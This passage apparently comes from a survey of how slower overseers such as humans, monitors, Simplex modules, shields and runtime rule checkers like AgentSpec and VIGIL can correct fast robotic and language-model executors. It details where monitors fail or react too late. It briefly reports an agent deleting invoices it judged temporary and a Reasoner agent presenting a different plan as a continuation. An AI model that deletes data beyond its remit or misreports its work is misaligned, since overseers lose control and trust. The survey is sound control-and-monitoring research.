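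*Libra-VLA* (Wei, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) replaces the vector with a queue of rough movements. Its slow part divides each dimension of movement into ten ranges and predicts a range for each of the next ten steps. On a scale from −1 to 1, for example, a movement of 0.37 to the right becomes "between 0.2 and 0.4". The fast part takes the next few entries from the queue and uses its own visual encoder to turn them into exact movements. It doesn't receive the instruction, so all its information about the goal comes through the queue.

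This let Wei and colleagues measure how detailed the slow part's orders should be. They changed the number of ranges and ran 500 simulated trials on each of four groups of tasks, including one, called Goal, that tests whether the robot follows instructions:

| Ranges per dimension | Success on Goal tasks | Success on all tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38.6% | 79.0% |
| 10 | 98.0% | 97.2% |
| 50 | 95.0% | 94.9% |
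| 100 | 92.8% | 93.9% |

With two ranges, the queue conveys little more than left or right, and the fast part often can't identify its task. With 100, the slow part has to be precise about movements it predicts poorly, and its mistakes carry over to the fast part. In this system, the slow part did best when it gave a clear direction and left the details to the fast part.

How closely the fast part followed the queue depended on its training. When Wei and colleagues trained it only on correct rough movements, it relied on them too heavily and did worse once the real slow part made mistakes, succeeding 96.0% of the time. The best version trained on correct movements first and switched to the slow part's own predictions as they improved. It succeeded 97.2% of the time because it had learned to compensate for small errors in those predictions. The difference is modest, but an executor that follows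 every instruction exactly also carries out the overseer's mistakes.

Unlike in OpenHelix, planning less often reduced success, which fell from 97.2% to 95.3% when each plan covered 25 steps instead of 10. Most of the fall came from the Goal tasks, where success dropped from 98.0% to 92.0%. The longer plans also saved little time, cutting the average time per decision from 122 milliseconds to 104. The slow part does nothing until the queue is empty, and nothing checks whether the remaining movements still make sense. If someone moves the cup at step 3 of a 25-step plan, the remaining movements still aim for its old position, and the fast part can correct only small deviations. Wei and colleagues acknowledge this and propose a confidence estimate that would trigger a new plan.

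Other designs from 2026 deal with the age of the guidance instead. *Leap-VLA* (2026) points out that the fast part of Fast-in-Slow uses the latest guidance however old it is. Leap-VLA gives its fast part the measured age of the guidance, so that it can learn to rely less on older guidance. *Asynchronous Robot Policies* (2026) builds a similar age marker into the slow part's memory. *CauSyncVLA* (2026) predicts what the memory would contain now, based on the last memory and the movements the robot has made since. On LIBERO-10, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, this raised success to 93.8%, from 91.2% for a version whose two parts ran synchronously.

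The driving system in *Think at 5 Hz, Act at 20 Hz* (2026) updates its guidance both on a schedule and in response to events. The slow process adds one camera frame to its memory every few control steps, and rebuilds the memory from scratch if the instruction changes or the system receives a notice while driving.

None of these methods would have fixed the first version of OpenHelix. An age marker shows that the fast part's guidance is 300 milliseconds old, but that makes no difference if a new vector would have been the same. It makes sense to check whether the slow part's output responds to events before working on how quickly it arrives.

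*Fast and Accurate* (2026) argues against making the fast part depend on a large model's internal features, because that model can then hold back the whole controller and engineers have trouble upgrading one part without the other. In its design, each system can choose actions without the other, and they exchange only actions. This arrangement resembles a backup controller more than a goal-setter, because either system could keep the robot moving if the other stopped.

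### Talkers, reasoners and interviewers

Conversational agents use the same arrangement, with text in the shared memory. *Agents Thinking Fast and Slow* (Christakopoulou, Mourad and Matarić, 2024) describes a sleep coach built at Google DeepMind from two agents. The Talker chats with the user. The Reasoner works through the conversation more slowly, looks up resources, and fills in a form about the user's sleep problem, goals, habits and bedroom. The form also records whether the coaching is in its understanding, goal-setting or planning phase. When the user writes, the Talker reads the latest form in the shared memory and usually replies at once, even if the Reasoner hasn't yet processed the message. Both agents use the same language model, but the Reasoner is slower because it takes more steps.

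This works well while the coach is getting to know the user, since a friendly follow-up question rarely depends on the latest version of the form. It works less well when the user asks for something that takes thought. In one example conversation, the user asks for a plan to deal with noise and light in the bedroom. The form still marks the conversation as being in the understanding phase, so the Talker improvises a plan without looking anything up. Christakopoulou and colleagues call this a snap judgement. To prevent it, the Talker waits for the Reasoner whenever the form marks the conversation as being in the planning phase. By the user's next message, the form is up to date, and the Talker copies out the Reasoner's answer.

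This rule's weakness is that the Reasoner also writes the phase, so the signal to wait is late for the same reason as the rest of the form. The rule can then miss a user's first request for a plan, as it did here. Checking the user's message directly would avoid the problem, because it wouldn't need the Reasoner. Christakopoulou and colleagues suggest something similar for future work, in which the Talker itself would determine whether a request needs slower thought.

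The slow Reasoner also made a mistake when it replaced the fast Talker's plan with a different one and presented it as a continuation. It offered to look more closely at the "first step" of the user's plan, which it said was choosing a calming colour palette, and offered a video about wall colours. But the plan the Talker had given the user began with making a list of noise sources. Christakopoulou and colleagues offer only example conversations as evidence and don't measure response time or the quality of the advice, so it isn't clear how often either kind of mistake occurs.

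The Reasoner's form records what the user has already said. *SparkMe* (2026) adds planning about what the user might say next. It is a multi-agent system that conducts research interviews from a topic guide. A planning step simulates ways the conversation could continue and uses them to choose exploratory questions. The aim is to cover the guide and follow up unexpected themes without using too many resources. An interviewer might leave the guide for a few minutes because the simulations suggest that a nurse's remark about night shifts will lead to a new theme.

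In tests with simulated interviewees, SparkMe covered more of the guide than earlier interview systems and found more new themes. The paper also reports that interviews with 70 experts from seven professions produced new insights, which other experts in the field validated. The comparison with earlier systems tested SparkMe as a whole, so it doesn't show how much the planning contributed.

### How tightly each channel binds the executor

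The channels differ in how many choices they leave to the fast part. The table runs roughly from the loosest to the tightest, with an invented message for each:

| Channel | Example | What the executor still decides | When the message goes out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored beliefs | "Noise keeps the user awake" | What to do about it | When the user reports something new |
| Agenda | "Ask about night shifts next" | The wording and the follow-up questions | When the interview has covered the topic |
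| Sentence | "Pick up the cup" | The grip, the path and the speed | When the hand holds the cup |
| Rough movements | "Right, between 0.2 and 0.4" | The exact movement | When the cup moves |
| Joint targets | An angle for each joint | The motor commands | Milliseconds later |

A vector could go almost anywhere in this table, because its content depends on training. OpenHelix's first vector contained about as much information as a sentence. With the extra training task, it also had to contain information about the movement. This flexibility means engineers can't tell from the design how much control the slow part has. They have to change or freeze the vector and see what the robot does. A sentence or a queue of movements is easier to inspect, though the executor may still not follow it.

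Sentences also have a drawback. In Hi Robot, which *Leap-VLA* cites as an example, a vision-language model turns the user's request into commands for a faster policy. Wei and colleagues object that the fast policy then has to translate words into movements, which is harder than refining a movement that is already roughly right. But people can use sentences too. A person watching the robot can say "the other cup" through the same channel as the slow model, but could not write a useful vector of 512 numbers.

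The format of a message doesn't determine how much authority it carries. Most of the sleep coach's form only informs the Talker, which may use the information well or badly. But the entry for the coaching phase selects the instructions that the Talker follows, and the word "planning" there makes the Talker wait and then repeat the Reasoner's answer. In the terms used earlier, most of the form is advice, but that one entry amounts to a takeover. A designer could give a line in an agenda the same force, for example by stopping the interviewer from moving on until it had asked about night shifts.

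An overseer that sends more detailed orders also needs to be faster, because those orders go out of date sooner. On this point, *SWIFT* (2026) contrasts the driving system DriveVLM-Dual, whose slow part sends a trajectory, with AsyncDriver, whose slow part sends guidance in words. If the car in front brakes, a trajectory from one second ago may run straight through it, but "take the second exit" is still correct.

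## How late can an overseer's correction come?

An overseer with full authority over a machine can still lose control of it by reacting too slowly. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (*Science*, 1960), the mathematician Norbert Wiener gave the example of a driver whose car may hit a wall before he can see the danger and stop. He pointed out that people may have the power to change a machine's course but lack the information to use it, like a patient with healthy muscles who can't stand because he can't feel the position of his legs. The owner of an automated bottle factory, for example, might go bankrupt from unsold stock before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener concluded that if a machine's action is "so fast and irrevocable that we have not the data to intervene", its users had better be sure they gave it the right purpose.

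Wiener's examples included IBM's checkers program, which could beat its programmer, Arthur Samuel, after 10 to 20 hours of play and learning. Samuel replied in *Science* in September that "A machine is not a genie" (reproduced in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*). He argued that any intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from them by rules the programmer specified. Years later, in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, he still wrote of Wiener's "obsession with the dangers of automation". But Samuel's reply concerns whether machines have a will, and the problem of speed doesn't depend on that, because a program without a will can carry out a mistaken instruction thousands of times before anyone notices.

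### Errors that grow

Suppose a delivery robot is 2 centimetres off its path, and a fault in its steering makes the deviation 5% larger at every step. The corridor leaves room for 20 centimetres, so the robot hits the wall once the error has grown tenfold. If the error grows by a factor $a$ each step and the system tolerates growth by a factor $M$, a correction that takes effect after $d$ steps is in time only if

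$$a^d \le M, \qquad\text{so}\qquad d \le \frac{\ln M}{\ln a}$$

With $a = 1.05$ and $M = 10$, the limit is 47 steps. At ten steps a second, that is 4.7 seconds, which is little time for a person who has to look up and take in the scene before correcting anything.

Making the corridor ten times as wide only doubles the limit, from 47 steps to 94. With the original width, the limit falls to 24 steps if the error grows by 10% a step instead of 5%. A robot that takes 100 steps a second reaches the 47-step limit in less than half a second.

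The monitor can use up most of this time. If it can't distinguish the fault from ordinary wobble until the robot is 10 centimetres off course, 33 of the 47 steps have passed before it raises an alarm. The overseer then has 1.4 seconds to choose a correction and get it to the robot.

The coding agent's reviewer had a correction delay of 40 seconds, during which the agent issued eight commands. If each command built on the mistake and made it 5% worse, the damage would have grown by about half. At ten times the speed, the agent would issue about 71 commands before the same reviewer's correction took effect, and by then the damage would have grown 32-fold.

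### Errors that pile up

Many errors don't compound, but their losses add up because the executor repeats them until it is corrected. Suppose 50 customer-service agents each take two actions a second, and a faulty rule makes every action a mistaken $5 refund. If a correction arrives after one minute, the agents will have made 6,000 refunds, costing $30,000. A company that could afford to lose only $1,000 would have to stop them within two seconds.

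Here the harm is proportional to both the delay and the number of agents, so halving the delay halves the loss. This kind of error is easy to underestimate because a supervisor who watched one agent for that minute would see only 120 of the 6,000 bad refunds. Halving the delay has a larger effect when the error grows over time. The robot's deviation would have grown about threefold after half the permitted time, compared with tenfold after all of it.

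Errors can accumulate even when the executor isn't fast. Wiener's factory makes bottles at an ordinary industrial pace, but its owner's correction comes six months late.

### Actions that nobody can undo

Both calculations assume that a late correction still prevents some of the harm. That assumption fails when an agent deletes the only copy of a file, because the harm is complete after one action. Even an overseer that reacts within a millisecond of the deletion is too late. It can prevent the deletion only if the executor waits before acting while the overseer decides whether to veto.

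Waiting for approval is practical if only irreversible actions require it. In the earlier example, approving all 200 commands at 15 seconds each took 50 minutes. If only three of them are irreversible, approving those takes 45 seconds. But those three are hard to identify. The agent that classed sample invoices as temporary files would have judged deleting them harmless, so a fixed rule requiring approval for every deletion is safer than relying on the agent's judgement.

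Designers can also make an action reversible for a while. A program can move deleted files to a holding folder for a day, or delay outgoing emails by a minute. The overseer then has a known deadline, and the agent can keep working. This isn't possible for every action. For example, a trade on a stock exchange takes effect at once and involves another party.

Approval beforehand also works only if the executor can safely wait for it. A moving car can't, so some vehicles have a backup controller that brakes while there is still room to stop.

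### Late channels and thin channels

A correction can also fail because the channel carries too little information. For linear systems, in which effects are proportional to their causes, control theorists have worked out how much is enough. The data-rate theorem, which Sekhar Tatikonda and Sanjoy Mitter were among the first to prove in a general form, sets a minimum on the number of bits per step, $R$:

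$$R > \sum_{|\lambda_i| > 1} \log_2 |\lambda_i|$$

Each $\lambda_i$ is the growth factor of one mode, a pattern of deviation that grows or shrinks independently of the others. The sum includes only the unstable modes, which are those that grow. If the channel carries less than this sum, no controller can stabilise the system.

The delivery robot has one unstable mode, with a growth factor of 1.05, so it needs just over $\log_2 1.05$, or 0.07 bits a step. One yes-or-no message every 14 steps is enough. To see why, suppose the robot can't sense its own deviation and knows only that it is somewhere in a band 10 centimetres wide:

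1. The uncertainty grows with the error, so after 14 steps the band is 19.8 centimetres wide.
2. The overseer, which can see the robot, sends one bit meaning "left half" or "right half".
3. The possible range shrinks to 9.9 centimetres, and the robot steers back by the distance to the middle of that half.
4. The band is now slightly narrower than at the start, and the cycle repeats.

Suppose the overseer can send millions of bits over an excellent video link, but its corrections take effect six seconds late. By then the error has grown almost 19-fold, and the robot hit the wall more than a second earlier. More bits describe the error more precisely, but they don't reduce its growth during the delay. The theorem doesn't cover this problem because it guarantees only that the deviation stays within some bound, which may be wider than the corridor.

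The theorem also assumes that both ends of the channel know how the robot behaves and that the bit carries relevant information. OpenHelix's vector of 512 numbers could carry a lot of information, but it barely changed with new images. Still, when a short message can identify the problem, it makes sense to send it first. A model that monitors a coding agent could send "stop" as soon as it detects a suspicious deletion and write its explanation afterwards.

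### Correcting too often

A late overseer may try to compensate by intervening more often, which can make matters worse. *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (Eslami and Yu, 2026) analyses an AI agent (the overseer) that changes an ordinary controller (the executor) while the controller is running. The agent can have one of five levels of authority. At the first level, everything is fixed in advance. At the second, the agent can adjust the controller's parameters. At the third, it can switch between ready-made controllers, at the fourth it can rearrange how the components connect, and at the fifth it can rewrite the goal. Each level keeps the powers of the levels below and adds delays of its own.

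Eslami and Yu treat stability as a budget that all these powers draw on. For an agent that adjusts parameters and switches controllers, the margin left over is

$$\lambda = \gamma - L_\theta\,\rho - \beta\,\bar{\tau} - \frac{\ln \nu}{\tau_a}$$

Here $\gamma$ is the rate at which deviations die out when the agent leaves the controller alone. The agent adjusts parameters at rate $\rho$ and switches controllers every $\tau_a$ seconds on average. The total delay $\bar{\tau}$ is the time spent on sensing, reasoning, calling tools and switching. One switch can multiply a measure of the deviation by at most $\nu$, while $L_\theta$ and $\beta$ convert the adjustment rate and the delay into lost stability. If $\lambda$ is above zero, deviations die out.

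Eslami and Yu simulated a small system with two controllers, each stable on its own:

| | Stable run | Unstable run |
|---|---|---|
| Stability available | 0.609 | 0.609 |
| Cost of adjusting parameters | 0.120 | 2.800 |
| Cost of delay | 0.075 (0.03 s) | 0.500 (0.20 s) |
| Cost of switching | 0.197 (every 4 s) | 1.971 (every 0.4 s) |
| Margin left | +0.217 | −4.662 |

The unstable run changed all three quantities at once. Of the three, delay reduced the margin least, and alone it would have left the margin positive. But delay also determines how often the agent can safely switch. With this system's constants and no parameter adjustment, the formula requires at least 1.3 seconds between switches with no delay, 2.2 seconds with a delay of 0.1 seconds, and 7.2 seconds with a delay of 0.2 seconds. Above a delay of about 0.24 seconds, the formula no longer guarantees stability at any switching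 rate.

A slower overseer should change course less often. Suppose a reviewer tells a coding agent to use a different library, then sees more failing tests and tells it to switch back. If the failures came from commands that ran before her first message took effect, she has reversed a good correction because of old evidence. Eslami and Yu point out that even an agent that always picks the controller that currently looks best can destabilise the system this way. They propose hysteresis, in which the agent switches only when the evidence favours another controller by a clear margin, so a small change can't make it switch back.

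The condition is sufficient for stability but not necessary, so a system can be stable with a negative margin. Two runs are also weak evidence that the margin's sign reliably predicts instability. Without delay, the predicted boundary is 1.3 seconds between switches, but the paper gives the simulated boundary as about 1.2 in one place and 1.35 in another. The runs did not involve a language model, and Eslami and Yu acknowledge that the constants would be hard to estimate for one. When several agents share a system, none can check the whole budget alone, because each controls only some of the delays and switches.

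### Messages that arrive in the middle of a task

Language-model agents add a delay of their own, because many of them read new messages only between units of work. Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Engagement Process*, propose a formal model in which actions and observations happen separately along one timeline, so that a message can arrive while an action is still under way. In one test, a simulated assistant wrote a long workplace document while emails with deadlines came in. Li and colleagues compared three ways of receiving them, each over 1,000 episodes with the document as a single unit of work and 1,000 with it divided into milestones. These are the averages, with delay in units of simulated time:

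| When the assistant sees new emails | Missed deadlines | Delay before first response | Score on the document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between units of work | 53.3% | 12.7 | 1.00 |
| At fixed intervals | 43.5% | 10.7 | 0.99 |
| On arrival, interrupting the work | 31.0% | 6.9 | 0.99 |

Interruptions did almost no harm to the document. Shorter units of work also reduced missed deadlines. The assistant that read emails only between units missed 59.8% of deadlines when the document was one unit and 46.7% when milestones divided it into shorter ones.

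In another test, a simulated agent tutored a student while several dishes cooked. Checking the kitchen at fixed intervals cut the average delay in noticing a signal from 74 units to 18, yet the agent saved slightly fewer of the dishes with strict time limits, 71.8% instead of 74.5%. A lower average delay is of little use if the delay still exceeds the limit when a dish needs attention. When signals interrupted the tutoring, the agent saved 93.6% of these dishes. A preset kitchen response that ran before the agent took over did almost as well, at 91.3%.

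The set-up partly determines the direction of these results, because an assistant can't answer an email it can't see. The size of the results depends on the deadlines and task lengths that Li and colleagues chose. Simulated time also advanced with the amount of text the model generated, not with a real clock.

The time an overseer spends thinking also delays its correction. Li and colleagues trained a simple learner to choose among five levels of deliberation, from quick and inaccurate to slow and accurate. When deliberation took no time during training, the learner chose the slowest level in 93.6% of later tasks and missed 79.0% of the deadlines. A learner trained with deliberation that took time missed no deadlines and succeeded in 46.7% of tasks, compared with 16.1% for the first learner.

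They also trained a small language model, Qwen3-8B, on maths problems and rewarded it only for correct answers within a stated length. With a limit of 1,000 tokens (word fragments), it averaged 421 and answered correctly within the limit 73.3% of the time. A version rewarded for correctness alone averaged 1,892 tokens and did so only 28.4% of the time, though its answers were slightly more accurate overall (78.6% compared with 76.5%). If a model that monitors another could be trained in the same way, it might reach its verdicts several times faster with a small loss of accuracy.

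An agent can read a message promptly and still act on it incorrectly. *Async-RBench* (Zeng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 200 tasks in which a main agent delegates parts of the work to subagents and carries on while they run. A controller holds back each subagent's result until the main agent reaches a suitable point, such as after it has settled on a plan. The new result might overturn earlier work, repeat something the agent already knew, or be out of date. In one task, an old offer arrives after the agent has negotiated and saved a better price of $42, so the agent should leave the agreement alone.

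Zeng and colleagues scored each response out of 100. Half the score depended on the outcome, and half on whether the agent made the necessary changes, kept valid work, avoided forbidden changes and repeated the right checks. They ran nine agents three times on every task, and scores ranged from 19.2 for Gemini 3 Flash High to 45.1 for Claude Sonnet 5. For three of the agents, they also tested two alternatives from the same starting points. Recovery programs written for each event scored 96 to 99, and continuations generated without the new result scored 4 to 16. This suggests that the agents used the messages, but far less well than they could have.

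They did worst with duplicate reports, averaging 8.6, and with failed subagents, averaging 12.2. Both cases call for restraint, because most of the existing work is still valid. The averages are also low partly because an agent received zero if it finished before the message reached it, which is the simplest way for an overseer's correction to come too late. In one scheduling task, an agent gave its final answer while a required set of plans was still in a subagent's workspace, and the shutdown cancelled the delivery.

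Zeng and colleagues also tried telling three of the agents to rebuild their remaining plan after every message. This raised scores by only 2.6 to 3.5 points and required 7.5% to 10.2% more model calls. Average task success was 29.7% when the main agent received all the results together at the end and 26.0% when they arrived one by one. All nine agents did better with the single batch.

Interruptions helped in the email test, perhaps because the emails were separate jobs with their own deadlines. The subagents' results, by contrast, all concerned one job and made more sense together. An overseer might therefore interrupt an agent for an urgent error and save other comments for the next natural break. Neither test settles how agents handle an overseer's corrections. In Zeng and colleagues' study, the main agent had to judge the subagents' reports for itself, whereas a correction such as "restore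 that folder" states what has to change.

### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, a fault in its trading software cost Knight Capital, a US brokerage firm, more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission described the failure in its 2013 order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*. Knight's order router divided each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the market. In the days before, staff had installed new code on the router's servers, but a technician missed one of the eight. The new code reused a flag that, on the missed server, activated an old function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003, and a change in 2005 had disconnected it from the code that counted filled shares. Power Peg therefore kept sending orders after the customer's order had been filled.

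The market opened at 9:30. Over the next 45 minutes, while processing 212 small customer orders, the router sent millions of orders and made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or about 1,500 trades a second. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want in 80 companies, and owing about $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others. Samuel was right that a machine like this does only what its programmers put into it, but Wiener's warning still applied.

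Knight's staff could have known about the problem before trading began. From about 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent 97 automated emails that referred to the router and described an error as "Power Peg disabled". But Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived.

Once the orders were flowing, staff made things worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly. Incoming orders then activated Power Peg on those servers too. Staff had the authority to change anything on the router, but they had misidentified the fault. Losses averaged about $10 million a minute, so a wrong correction was costly.

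Knight had also set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares collected, but it hadn't linked the account to any control that could block orders. At the morning's average rate, the account would have passed that limit in about a second. No one at Knight could have reacted that quickly, but a program that checked the total before each order could have stopped the router at the limit.

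## How can an overseer enforce limits without directing every step?

The automatic check that Knight Capital lacked would have let its router trade freely until the account reached its limit. An overseer of this kind needs the authority to block or replace the executor's actions but seldom uses it, so the executor keeps most of its speed. Choosing when to step in is difficult because it is often too late once something has visibly gone wrong.

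### Stepping in while the backup can still cope

The Simplex architecture pairs a high-performance controller that is not fully verified with a simple backup controller that is. A decision module lets the high-performance controller act and switches to the backup when necessary. Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998), in *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*, described it as a way to install a new controller while a machine is running, and demonstrated it on equipment that deposits thin films in semiconductor manufacturing. Lui Sha, one of the designers, explained the general idea in "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity" (2001). According to Crenshaw (2008), the combined system keeps the safety of the backup and gains the features of the high-performance controller. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares Simplex to a driving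 instructor's car, which has two steering wheels and two sets of brakes.

The module has to switch to the backup before a violation becomes unavoidable. A car travelling at 20 m/s, ten metres from a wall, has not hit anything yet, but it can no longer brake in time. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state recoverable if the backup can keep the system within its limits from that state onward. At each check, the module has to switch if anything the executor might do before the next check could make the state unrecoverable.

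Suppose a car approaches a stationary obstacle at speed $v$ = 20 m/s. The executor can accelerate at $a$ = 2 m/s², the backup can brake at $b$ = 5 m/s², and the module decides every $T$ seconds. In the worst case, the executor accelerates for a whole period before the module can act again. The module must therefore step in if the obstacle is closer than

$$d = vT + \tfrac{1}{2}aT^2 + \frac{(v+aT)^2}{2b}$$

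If the module decides every half second, the car can cover 10.25 metres and reach 21 m/s before the next decision. Braking from that speed takes another 44.1 metres, so the module must step in with at least 54.4 metres left. If it decides every tenth of a second, it needs 42.8 metres. A person who looked up every two seconds would need 101.6 metres.

A slower overseer must therefore restrict the executor earlier, even if its judgement is just as good. Suppose the car's route turns off 44 metres before the obstacle. The faster module lets the car reach the turning, while the slower one brakes first, although the car was never going to hit anything. Knowing the executor's next action would let the slower module wait longer. If the executor had to commit to holding its speed for the next half second, the slower module could wait until the car was 50 metres from the obstacle, because it would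 no longer have to allow for acceleration.

All these distances depend on the model of the car being right. If rain reduces the braking from 5 m/s² to 3 and the module still steps in at 54.4 metres, the car hits the obstacle at almost 9 m/s. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* (2026) likewise finds that the way engineers describe the backup's recoverable region limits how good the switching rule can be. The guarantee also depends on the module and the backup running in every control cycle. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that if an operating system fault crashes either one, the machine loses its protection.

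The backup doesn't have to stop the system. Auto GCAS, which prevents fighter aircraft from flying into the ground, can't stop an aircraft in mid-air, so its backup is a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls it up (*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, 2021). Some later designs relax the requirement to verify the backup in advance. *Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers* (Mehmood, Bak and colleagues, 2021) removes it and relies on checks while the system runs.

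### Replacing one action at a time

Shielding interferes less than Simplex, which hands the whole job to the backup for a while. A shield changes a single action and leaves the executor in charge. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) developed the method for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. Without protection, such a program may have to crash many times before it learns not to. The shield either gives the learner a list of safe actions to choose from, or lets it choose freely and replaces only unsafe choices.

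One of their examples is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. Up to 1 litre a second flows out, and between 1 and 2 flow in while the valve is open. To limit wear, the valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each change. If the learner opens the valve at 94 litres, as many as 6 more could flow in before the valve may close again, which would fill the tank. The shield therefore blocks the learner from opening the valve above 93 litres, although the tank isn't overflowing yet.

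To find such thresholds, Alshiekh and colleagues treat the problem as a game against an environment that can set any flow the model allows. The shield blocks an action only if the environment could then force a violation. For the tank, the game had 602 states and the computation took less than a second. They prove that no shield could block fewer actions and still guarantee the rule in every environment that fits the model. The shield must therefore be stricter when the model is vaguer. If engineers knew that the inflow was always exactly 1 litre a second, for example, the shield could let the valve open with up to 96 litres in the tank.

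In a simulation where a car learned to drive round a block, the shielded learner never hit a wall and learned faster than the unshielded one, which was still crashing at the end. In an Atari submarine game, the shield prevented every violation of two rules about surfacing without changing the learner's performance. In a third test, a robot had to visit marked areas on a 15-by-9 grid. It found the best route only when it ranked three moves and the shield carried out the highest-ranked safe one. When the robot proposed a single move, the shield chose the replacement if that move was unsafe, and the robot settled on a worse route.

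In these experiments, the submarine learner received only the screen image, but its shield read the state of the game directly from the simulator. A shield on a real vehicle has to rely on sensors, which can be wrong.

Shielding can also leave the learner dependent on the shield. In one version, when the shield replaces an unsafe action with a safe one, the learner credits the resulting reward to the unsafe action, so it may never learn to avoid that action. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore keep the shield active after training. A year without accidents would not justify removing the shield, because the shield would be the reason for that record.

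### When some events can't be prevented

A shield can block any action the learner takes, but some events aren't under the overseer's control. In the 1980s, Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham developed a theory for this situation. They called it supervisory control theory, though their supervisor has much less authority than Sheridan's. As *Supervisory Control Theory with Event Forcing* (Reniers and Cai, 2024) describes it, the supervisor only permits or forbids events, and the system determines which permitted event occurs.

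The theory divides events into controllable ones, which the supervisor can forbid, and uncontrollable ones, which it can't. Write $L$ for all the sequences of events the system can produce, $K$ for those that the rule permits, including their beginnings, and $\Sigma_u$ for the uncontrollable events. A supervisor can enforce exactly $K$ only if

$$K\Sigma_u \cap L \subseteq K$$

In words, if an uncontrollable event can follow a permitted sequence, the longer sequence must be permitted too. This is the controllability condition.

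Suppose a coding agent can run tests and can merge its change into the main version of a program. Once the change is there, a scheduled job may deploy it to customers at any moment, and the supervisor can't stop the job. The rule is that tests must run before deployment. If each event happens at most once, the rule permits two complete sequences:

- test, merge, deploy
- merge, test, deploy

The second sequence makes the condition fail because, after "merge", the scheduled job may run before the tests do, which gives "merge, deploy" and breaks the rule. The supervisor therefore has to forbid merging until the tests have run, even though merging first would often be fine. This leaves only the first sequence, which meets the condition.

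If the supervisor could also delay the scheduled deployment, it could let the agent merge first. More control over the later event would let it restrict the earlier one less. Reniers and Cai study a different extension, in which the supervisor can force certain events to happen before an uncontrollable one. If it could force the tests to run right after the merge, merging first would be safe again.

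Ramadge and Wonham showed that when a rule fails the condition, there is always one largest set of permitted sequences that meets it. If two sets each meet the condition, their union does too, because any sequence in the union came from one of the two sets, and an uncontrollable event after it leads to another sequence in the same set. The union of all such sets is therefore the largest, and the supervisor that permits exactly this set is the least restrictive one. *Synthese des Controleurs Optimaux pour les Systemes a Evenements Discrets* (2011) describes an algorithm that tests a rule and computes this set.

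The largest set can also be empty. If an untested change were already in the main version, the scheduled job could deploy it before the supervisor acted, so no supervisor could enforce the rule. A supervisor could also keep every rule by forbidding everything, so the theory often adds a requirement that the system can always still finish its task. In this example, that requirement would fail if the test server broke down, because the agent could never merge.

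### Runtime rules for language agents

A language agent acts through tool calls, such as running a program or changing a booking, so software can check each call before it takes effect. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) introduced a small language for writing such checks. Each rule names an event, a condition and a response. For example, when the agent is about to transfer money and the recipient isn't a family member, the system asks the user to confirm. Other responses stop the agent, carry out a predefined action or make the model reconsider.

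Wang and colleagues wrote 25 rules for a test set with 25 kinds of risky code. For two of these kinds, the agent's code did not contain the flaw. For the rest, the rules flagged 333 of the 364 programs that the agent tried to run, or 91%. On inspection, 58 of the flagged programs were harmless. The rules flagged only 3 of 25 programs for side-channel flaws, which leak secrets indirectly.

The rules stopped a simulated household robot from carrying out any of the dangerous tasks in ten categories. Without the rules, it carried out as many as 79% of the dangerous tasks in a category. With them, it completed 54.3% of safe tasks, down from 58.6%. Checking the rules' conditions took 1 to 3 milliseconds, while an average run lasted about 10 seconds for the robot and 25 seconds for the coding agent.

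Wang and colleagues wrote these rules by hand from the test set's own descriptions of the risks, which gave the rules an advantage. They also had OpenAI's o1 model write rules from a few examples. For the robot, 95.6% of what o1's rules stopped was dangerous, but they caught only 71% of the dangerous tasks. Some were also crude, such as one that banned all pouring, which would stop the robot from watering a plant.

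AgentSpec examines one pending action at a time, and some violations only become apparent across several. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VIGIL*, give the example of an agent that processes dashcam video for a self-driving system. It estimates how the camera moved, then uses the estimate to pick out moving objects. Each call is legitimate, but the agent never validated the estimate, as its instructions required. VIGIL turns written instructions into logical conditions on the whole history of a run and tests each new call against them. On 152 recorded runs, its designers compared it with AgentSpec, with Progent, which limits the tool calls an agent may make, and with a language model that judged the whole run:

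| Method | Violating runs caught (of 72) | Good runs flagged (of 80) |
|---|---|---|
| VIGIL | 69 | 8 |
| AgentSpec | 34 | 12 |
| Progent | 40 | 47 |
| Language model as judge | 48 | 5 |

Progent flagged so many good runs because each policy became a list of permitted calls in the comparison, and such a list rarely contains every safe command. The judge raised the fewest false alarms but missed a third of the violations. These runs suited VIGIL because many violations depended on earlier steps. On two other benchmarks, where a single action is usually enough to identify a violation, VIGIL did only slightly better than AgentSpec.

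VIGIL took an average of 4.38 seconds per run. Translating the instructions with a language model took 4.05 seconds of that, but a developer could store the translation and reuse it. The logical check took 0.27 seconds. VIGIL's mistakes came from actions it couldn't observe and from bad translations. In one run, a script made an unencrypted archive and deleted the original file before anything had checked the archive, but VIGIL detected only one call to the script. In another, the instructions restricted "bulk" changes to a calendar, but the translation left out "bulk", so VIGIL flagged the rescheduling of a single meeting.

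### What an agent does after a refusal

VIGIL's comparison used recorded runs, so it doesn't show how an agent behaves once something blocks it. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied live customer-service agents. Its system, Agent-C, enforces rules about order, such as identifying a customer before opening an order. If the model starts to write a call that breaks a rule, Agent-C has it generate another. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, compliance rose from 77.4% to 100%, and the share of tasks completed rose from 71.8% to 75.2%. With GPT-5, compliance rose from 83.7% to 100% and task completion from 66.1% to 70.6%.

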